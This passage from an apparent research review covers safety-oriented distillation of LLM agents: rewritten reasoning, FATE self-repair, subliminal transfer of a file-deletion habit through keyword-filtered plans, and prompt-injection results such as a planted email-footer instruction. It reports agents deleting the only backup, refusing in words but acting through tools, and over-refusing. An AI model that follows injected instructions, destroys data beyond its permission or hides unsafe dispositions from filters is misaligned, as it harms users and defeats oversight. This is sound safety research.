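| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting, then general DPO | 99.8 | 26.4 | 70.4 |

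The harm-accepting teacher's students used the harmful tool more often, but the differences are far smaller than on ManagerBench and less reliable. Qwen called a tool in 99% of scenarios before training, but training on the science answers made it much worse at calling tools, so its low rates of harmful tool use partly reflect a failure to call any tool. The benchmark also counts unfinished runs as safe. If it counted them as unsafe, both Granite students would fail in 94% to 98% of scenarios under five of the six kinds of pressure.

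The last row shows that, after DPO, Granite seldom used the tool when its name was alarming but still used it in 70% of scenarios when the name sounded innocent. The scenario stated the harm in both cases, so Granite had learned to avoid the alarming name much better than the harmful action. Testing a remedy only with alarming names could therefore overstate how well it works.

### Hidden dispositions and written decisions

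Neither Tang and Yen nor Gisler and colleagues rewrote a demonstration that contained a safety decision. The science answers included no harmful requests or refusals, and the sentences in the dolphin experiment didn't require a model to decide anything. The results therefore can't show whether a warning that the archives are the only backup would survive a paraphrase, or whether the student would learn to look for such a warning.

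The decision written in a demonstration and the disposition hidden in its wording can also differ. A careless student might faithfully rewrite the teacher's question to the user but leave traces of its own carelessness in the wording. Another rewrite might replace the question with a delete command but keep much of a careful teacher's vocabulary. A developer reading the text would catch only the second problem. To catch the first, they would have to test the rewriter on choices like those in ManagerBench before using it, since a test of refusals could miss the difference.

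Tang and Yen's teachers would allow a direct comparison. Both could write disk-space runs in which the agent opens the note and asks, and the comparison would use only runs whose actions and reasons match across the two teachers. For each teacher, students would paraphrase the runs, train on the paraphrases, and then face new requests involving other files. If both groups of students asked equally often, the written decision would have outweighed the hidden disposition. A third group, trained only on the harm-avoiding teacher's science answers, would show how much checking and asking a disposition can produce without demonstrations of either.

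## Agents: rewriting what is said and what is done

An agent can do harm with a tool call regardless of the text that accompanies it, so evidence about text applies only partly to agents. For example, Tang and Yen's student models differed far less on PropensityBench, where they had to call tools, than when they chose between written options.

With $r$ for the reasoning, $a$ for the tool call and $o$ for its result, a trajectory of $H$ steps is

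$$\tau=(r_1,a_1,o_1,\dots,r_H,a_H,o_H)$$

A rewriter can change the reasoning without invalidating the recorded results if it keeps the calls, because the server receives only the calls. If the rewriter changes call $a_k$, the recorded results from $o_k$ onwards may no longer be accurate, and the developer has to run the agent again from that step.

### New reasoning for the same actions

Developers already add reasoning to existing actions without changing the actions. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for actions that people had taken on a computer. For each step, its input was the task, the earlier steps, a screenshot and the action to explain.

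*UI-TARS* (2025) points out that a model that already knows the action may write a justification for it instead of the reasoning that would have led there. Its developers hid the recorded action, had the model propose reasoning and an action together several times, and kept the reasoning that led to the recorded action. This would be difficult for the disk-space run, because a student that seldom checks would seldom propose opening the note. If it did so 5% of the time, 20 attempts would produce at least one match only 64% of the time.

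The table shows what can happen to the last step of the disk-space run.

| Version | Reasoning before the last step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's original | "The note says these archives are the only backup, so I shouldn't delete them without asking." | Asks the user |
| Reworded | "Only backup, according to the note. The user should decide." | Asks the user |
| Reasoning no longer supports the action | "These are old archives and safe to remove." | Asks the user |
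| Action changed too | "These are old archives and safe to remove." | Deletes the archives |

A check that compares only tool calls would accept the third version. But a student trained on it would practise concluding that the archives are safe to remove, and that conclusion could easily lead to a delete command on a new request.

Comparing the reasoning with the action catches some of these errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discards any run in which the agent's description of a step disagrees with the call it made. That would remove a run in which the agent says it will ask a question and then deletes the files. It might not remove the third version, in which the agent describes its last step correctly but gives a bad reason for it. *GUI-Libra* (2026) also needs to filter for agreement, because its reasoning generator may choose a different action from the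 recorded one while the screen coordinates still come from the recording.

The reasons given in a demonstration can matter more than the action it shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios that tempted the model to reach its goal unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival's work. They kept only transcripts in which the model resisted, but its average rate of misconduct on three similar tests fell just from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses under extra instructions, which they removed before training. The model resisted in these transcripts too, but more often explained its choice in terms of its values. Training on the best set of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

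Rewriting also helped in a smaller dataset, where users asked Claude for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model, in its prompt. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The training data was ordinary chat, but the tests involved an agent with tools. However, this rewriting was meant to improve the substance of the answers. Instructions only to make the text sound like the student don't call for a stronger argument for stopping.

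### New actions need a new run

A rewriter that would be unlikely to open the note itself might replace that call with one that lists the files' dates. If the old result stays in place, the record shows the new command returning the warning about the only backup. The student doesn't train on the result itself, but it does learn to ask after reading it. In real use, the same command returns only dates, so nothing prompts the student to stop and ask.

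A developer can avoid this by restoring a copy of the server to its state before the change, executing the new call, and letting the student continue from the real result. The student might then never learn that the archives are the only backup, and the new run would be realistic but would no longer contain the safety decision.

Letting the student choose its own calls may also remove safety steps because they take extra time. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes two versions of a GPT-5.2 agent, one with written safety requirements in its prompt and one with only the task. On 30 tasks that both always completed, the version with safety requirements averaged 9.9 steps per run and the other averaged 8.7. A rewriter that preferred the shortest successful run would tend to cut the extra steps.

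### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A student model that learns to refuse a request in words may still carry it out with a tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes did this. In the worst case, the model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

Training on written refusals doesn't reliably close this gap. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three cases, the refusals carried over to tool calls and the model still handled harmless requests normally. But Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool-call tokens, and Granite and Mistral models stopped calling tools for harmless requests.

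Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, seem to carry over to agents better. *SecOPD* (2026) trained a model on text with a form of on-policy distillation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, the share of successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 4.7%. This result makes it more plausible that Fu and colleagues' token-by-token correction in chat would help agents, although ignoring a planted instruction is a different skill from refusing a user.

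A few demonstrations in which the agent refuses can affect safety more than many in which it continues. Kang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate a computer, using 2,740 runs. A larger Qwen model supplied successful runs of ordinary tasks and runs that avoided a hazard such as a phishing page, and the researchers selected another 81 in which the agent refused. The student avoided 66.3% of attacks on a safety benchmark when trained with those 81 runs, compared with 13.0% without them. A rewriter or filter that lost those refusals, about 3% of the dataset, could therefore have removed most of the benefit.

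When Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard-avoiding runs with more refusals, the student avoided about as many attacks (66.7%) but completed fewer ordinary tasks (43.2% instead of 49.7%). The safety benchmark also gives credit to an agent that avoids harm only because it fails at the task.

### FATE: repairing the agent's own failures

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, start with runs in which the agent itself went wrong. Their method, FATE, published in May, works in rounds:

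1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks called verifiers score each run for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of tools.
2. For each failure, the same agent reads the task, its failed run and the verifiers' feedback, and writes eight repaired versions of the whole run.
3. The verifiers score the repairs. Where the benchmark allows it, the program first resets the environment and executes each repair from the start.
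4. The agent trains on the best repairs with SFT, and then with reinforcement learning that rewards high-scoring repairs.

No person or stronger model writes the repairs. In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. A footer in the email contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to follow it. In the repaired run, the agent opens the email again, takes only the arrival time, updates the note and sends nothing.

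An agent could score perfectly on security by refusing everything. To prevent this, FATE discards repairs that fall below a minimum score for usefulness, refusal or tool use. On ordinary tasks, the minimums are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 out of 1. For harmful requests, the minimum for usefulness drops to 0.2, so a refusal can pass. FATE then removes any repair that another one matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one. It ranks the rest by

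$$r=\sum_{m} w_m z_m-\lambda\max_m w_m(1-z_m)$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$ and $w_m$ its weight. The second term penalises a repair for its largest weighted shortfall.

These rules could reject the right decision in the disk-space run. The table gives invented scores for four repairs, with FATE's minimums for an ordinary task.

| Repair | Security | Usefulness | No needless refusal | Tool use | Passes? |
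|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to free any space | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Opens the note and asks | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Opens the note and moves the archives to another disk | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Deletes the archives again | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |

Moving the archives is a good outcome if the agent has permission. If it doesn't, the only right action is to ask, but the rule that keeps refusals from being selected would also discard the question. The verifier would need to reward stopping at the right moment.

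FATE sets no minimum score for security. The deletion in the table fails only because the verifier for tool use marks it as unsafe. The ranking doesn't fully make up for the missing minimum, since on ordinary tasks usefulness has a weight of 0.35 and security only 0.20. For any non-negative $\lambda$, a repair that scored 0.5 for security would rank above one that scored 0.7 for usefulness if both had perfect scores otherwise.

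Unlike SDFT and ThinkSafe, FATE keeps the extra information in the prompt during training. According to its equations, the agent learns to produce the repair after reading the failed run and the feedback, neither of which it will have in real use. Training can therefore improve the agent on new tasks only if learning to repair bad runs also teaches it to avoid them.

Yin and colleagues tested for this on tasks kept out of training. AgentDojo measures how often a planted instruction succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's task. AgentHarm measures how often the agent carries out harmful requests and how often it properly refuses them. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B after two rounds.

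| Method | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out | Proper refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 | 15.6 |
| Reflexion | 67.4 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 71.9 |
| Tool Filter | 55.2 | 31.2 | – | – |
| SFT on the failed runs | 83.4 | 10.8 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| Own repairs, without verifier scoring | 62.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Own repairs, chosen for security only | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 70.3 |
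| Stronger model's repairs | 56.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |
| FATE without reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 36.1 | 17.2 | 75.0 |
| FATE | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 | 81.2 |

Reflexion gives the agent written notes on its past failures, and Tool Filter defends against prompt injection while the agent runs. Neither changes the model's weights. Compared with the untrained agent, FATE cuts successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6%, though the paper's abstract presents both figures as gains over strong baselines. FATE leads Tool Filter by 1.2 percentage points on attacks, and more than half of the attacks still succeed.

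The gains in task completion are more impressive. Under attack, the agent's completion rate was about 11 percentage points higher than with repairs chosen for security alone. On harmless tasks without attacks, its success rate rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, and needless refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. Four models from other families showed similar improvements on AgentDojo and AgentHarm.

It is less clear that the agent needs to write its own repairs. FATE did better than training on a stronger model's repairs, but Yin and colleagues don't name that model or say whether its repairs went through the same selection and reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, FATE's results were almost the same as those from the stronger model's repairs, so reinforcement learning could explain most of FATE's lead.

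### A deletion habit that survives filtering

FATE relies on verifiers to catch unsafe runs, but a student can also learn unsafe behavior from runs that contain nothing unsafe. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer deletion and passed this preference to a student through plans for harmless tasks.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with a file that contained exploit code. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as listing a directory or generating a report. A filter with 25 patterns, including "delet", "purge", "wipe" and "clean", removed every plan that matched one of them or named a destructive tool. The researchers then trained an untouched copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans.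 The plans were about eleven words each, and no tools ran while the teacher wrote them.

The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, with both destructive and reversible tools available. Dang and colleagues recorded the first action the student chose, not counting preparation such as gathering information. They also tested students in an environment that executed each tool call and returned the result, so the student could investigate before acting.

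Two control teachers helped to separate the effect of the deletion habit from the effects of training on any teacher's short plans. One had learned random harmless tasks. The other had learned the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion. The table gives percentages.

| Student's teacher | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, tools executed | Runs that ended in destruction |
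|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Learned random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learned reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Learned to delete | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Training on any of the teachers made students more likely to commit to an action at once, which raised the rate of destructive plans even when the teacher was harmless. That effect almost disappeared when the students could investigate first, but the deleting teacher's students kept the deletion habit and irreversibly destroyed something in a third of their runs.

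The size of the effect is uncertain, since the three training runs in the plan-only test gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also learned the behavior from Qwen teachers. When a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher, its average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended far below the starting point. Students still seldom deleted anything when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

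A second filter didn't help. Dang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model read the remaining plans and flag any hint of disposal. It found one call that the keyword filter had missed, but students trained on the cleaned data still took a destructive first action in 41.8% of tests.

Part of the signal may come from the filter itself. In the three main runs, it removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans, but almost none of the control teachers'. The student therefore saw plans for an unusual selection of tasks, and an auditor who approved each plan separately wouldn't notice this. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between the larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

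Copying the visible actions can't explain the habit either. The surviving plans from the deleting teacher used less consequential tools than those from the teacher that had learned reversible actions, so direct imitation should have made the student more careful. Dang and colleagues did not identify what transmitted the preference or test whether paraphrasing the plans would remove it.

In another experiment, the researchers rewrote actions instead of discarding runs. A teacher had learned to use a command that gives every user full access to a file, and they changed each such command to a restrictive one. The student still used the full-access setting first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did. This could be chance, since there were so few cases and only one run.

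A student can also pick up a careful habit from its teacher. Students of the teacher that preferred reversible actions wrongly chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that explicitly required deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions from the plans, so the students may have learned the preference through ordinary imitation.

### Correcting the student's first mistake

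A stronger model can also teach an agent by correcting individual steps in the agent's own run. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, SCoRe, in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*. The student first learns the basics from a small set of teacher runs, then attempts new tasks alone. If its final answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest mistake and replaces that step. The student continues from there, with real results from its tools, and the teacher steps in again if necessary. A run enters the training data only if it reaches the right answer.

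Because the student practises on its own runs, its errors should compound less. If it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the bound on its expected extra mistakes is

$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \;\text{ for imitation}, \qquad H\varepsilon \;\text{ for SCoRe}$$

With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 1.9 for imitation and 0.2 for SCoRe. The two bounds are not quite comparable, because $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the teacher's situations for imitation and in the student's own situations for SCoRe.

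Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a 72-billion-parameter teacher. Across eight tests of mathematics and factual research, the student averaged 43.0 after imitating whole teacher runs and 46.1 after supervised fine-tuning on its own runs with the mistakes corrected. Reinforcement learning from points just before those mistakes raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. They didn't measure safety.

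For the disk-space request, a developer would have to change what triggers a correction. Lyu and colleagues' teacher intervenes only when the final answer is wrong, and a run that freed 40 gigabytes would look like a success. The teacher would also have to correct the student's earlier mistake of skipping the note, rather than the delete command. Replacing the delete command with a question would teach the student to ask without having seen the reason to. If the teacher inserts only the command that opens the note, the student reads the warning and makes the decision itself, in its own words.

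*SteerDistill* (2026) has the student produce even the corrected step. The teacher explains what the student overlooked, and the student tries again from the same point. If the new attempt fails a check, the teacher refines its advice. The student later trains without the advice in its prompt, so it could learn a lesson about backups without any of the teacher's wording.

Correction can also come after the mistake. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a teacher takes over in the student's sandbox and repairs the damage, for instance by overwriting an incorrect output file. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) keeps the wrong step in the run and adds a reflection on it, followed by the correct action. Both methods suit mistakes that an agent can undo. If the agent has deleted the only backup, a later correction can only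 teach it to report the loss honestly.

Discarding corrected runs that fail a check again removes the hardest cases. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) had a teacher finish runs from points the student had reached, and students trained on all of these runs scored 30.75% on multi-turn tasks. Keeping only runs with a correct outcome lowered the score to 16.5%, mainly because only 37.2% of the teacher's continuations passed and the difficult recoveries were lost. Training on unchecked runs would keep those recoveries, but it would be risky for safety.

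The closest safety method to these is *SafeBranch* (2026), for agents that plan household tasks. It finds points where a safe and an unsafe action would both let the task continue, such as using a clean or a soiled plate for a peach, and trains the agent to prefer the safe one. The safe and unsafe runs are identical up to that point, so the training signal falls on the decision rather than the wording of the whole run. In the disk-space run, the safe action after listing the archives would be to open the note, and the unsafe one would be to delete the archives immediately.

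### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same agent separately on a teacher's safety runs, rewritten versions of those runs, and runs the agent produced itself, then compared what the agent did. Yin and colleagues compare the agent's own repairs with a stronger model's, but they don't have the agent rewrite the stronger model's repairs. Kutasov and colleagues compare answers before and after rewriting, but Claude wrote both the original answers and the rewrites.

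The paired GPT-5.2 agents described earlier would be a good starting point, because their creators kept 270 successful runs from each on the same tasks. A developer could train one student on the safe agent's original runs, a second on those runs with only the reasoning rewritten, and a third on new runs in which the student chose its own calls under the same safety requirements. Every student should train on the same tasks, since filtering out failed runs could otherwise remove different tasks from each set and distort the comparison.

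The test would need real tool calls in a sandbox, with some folders that hold the only backup and others that are disposable. Besides counting surviving backups, the developer should record whether the agent opened the note before deciding, and whether it freed the space when the note said the files were disposable. An agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score on surviving backups alone.
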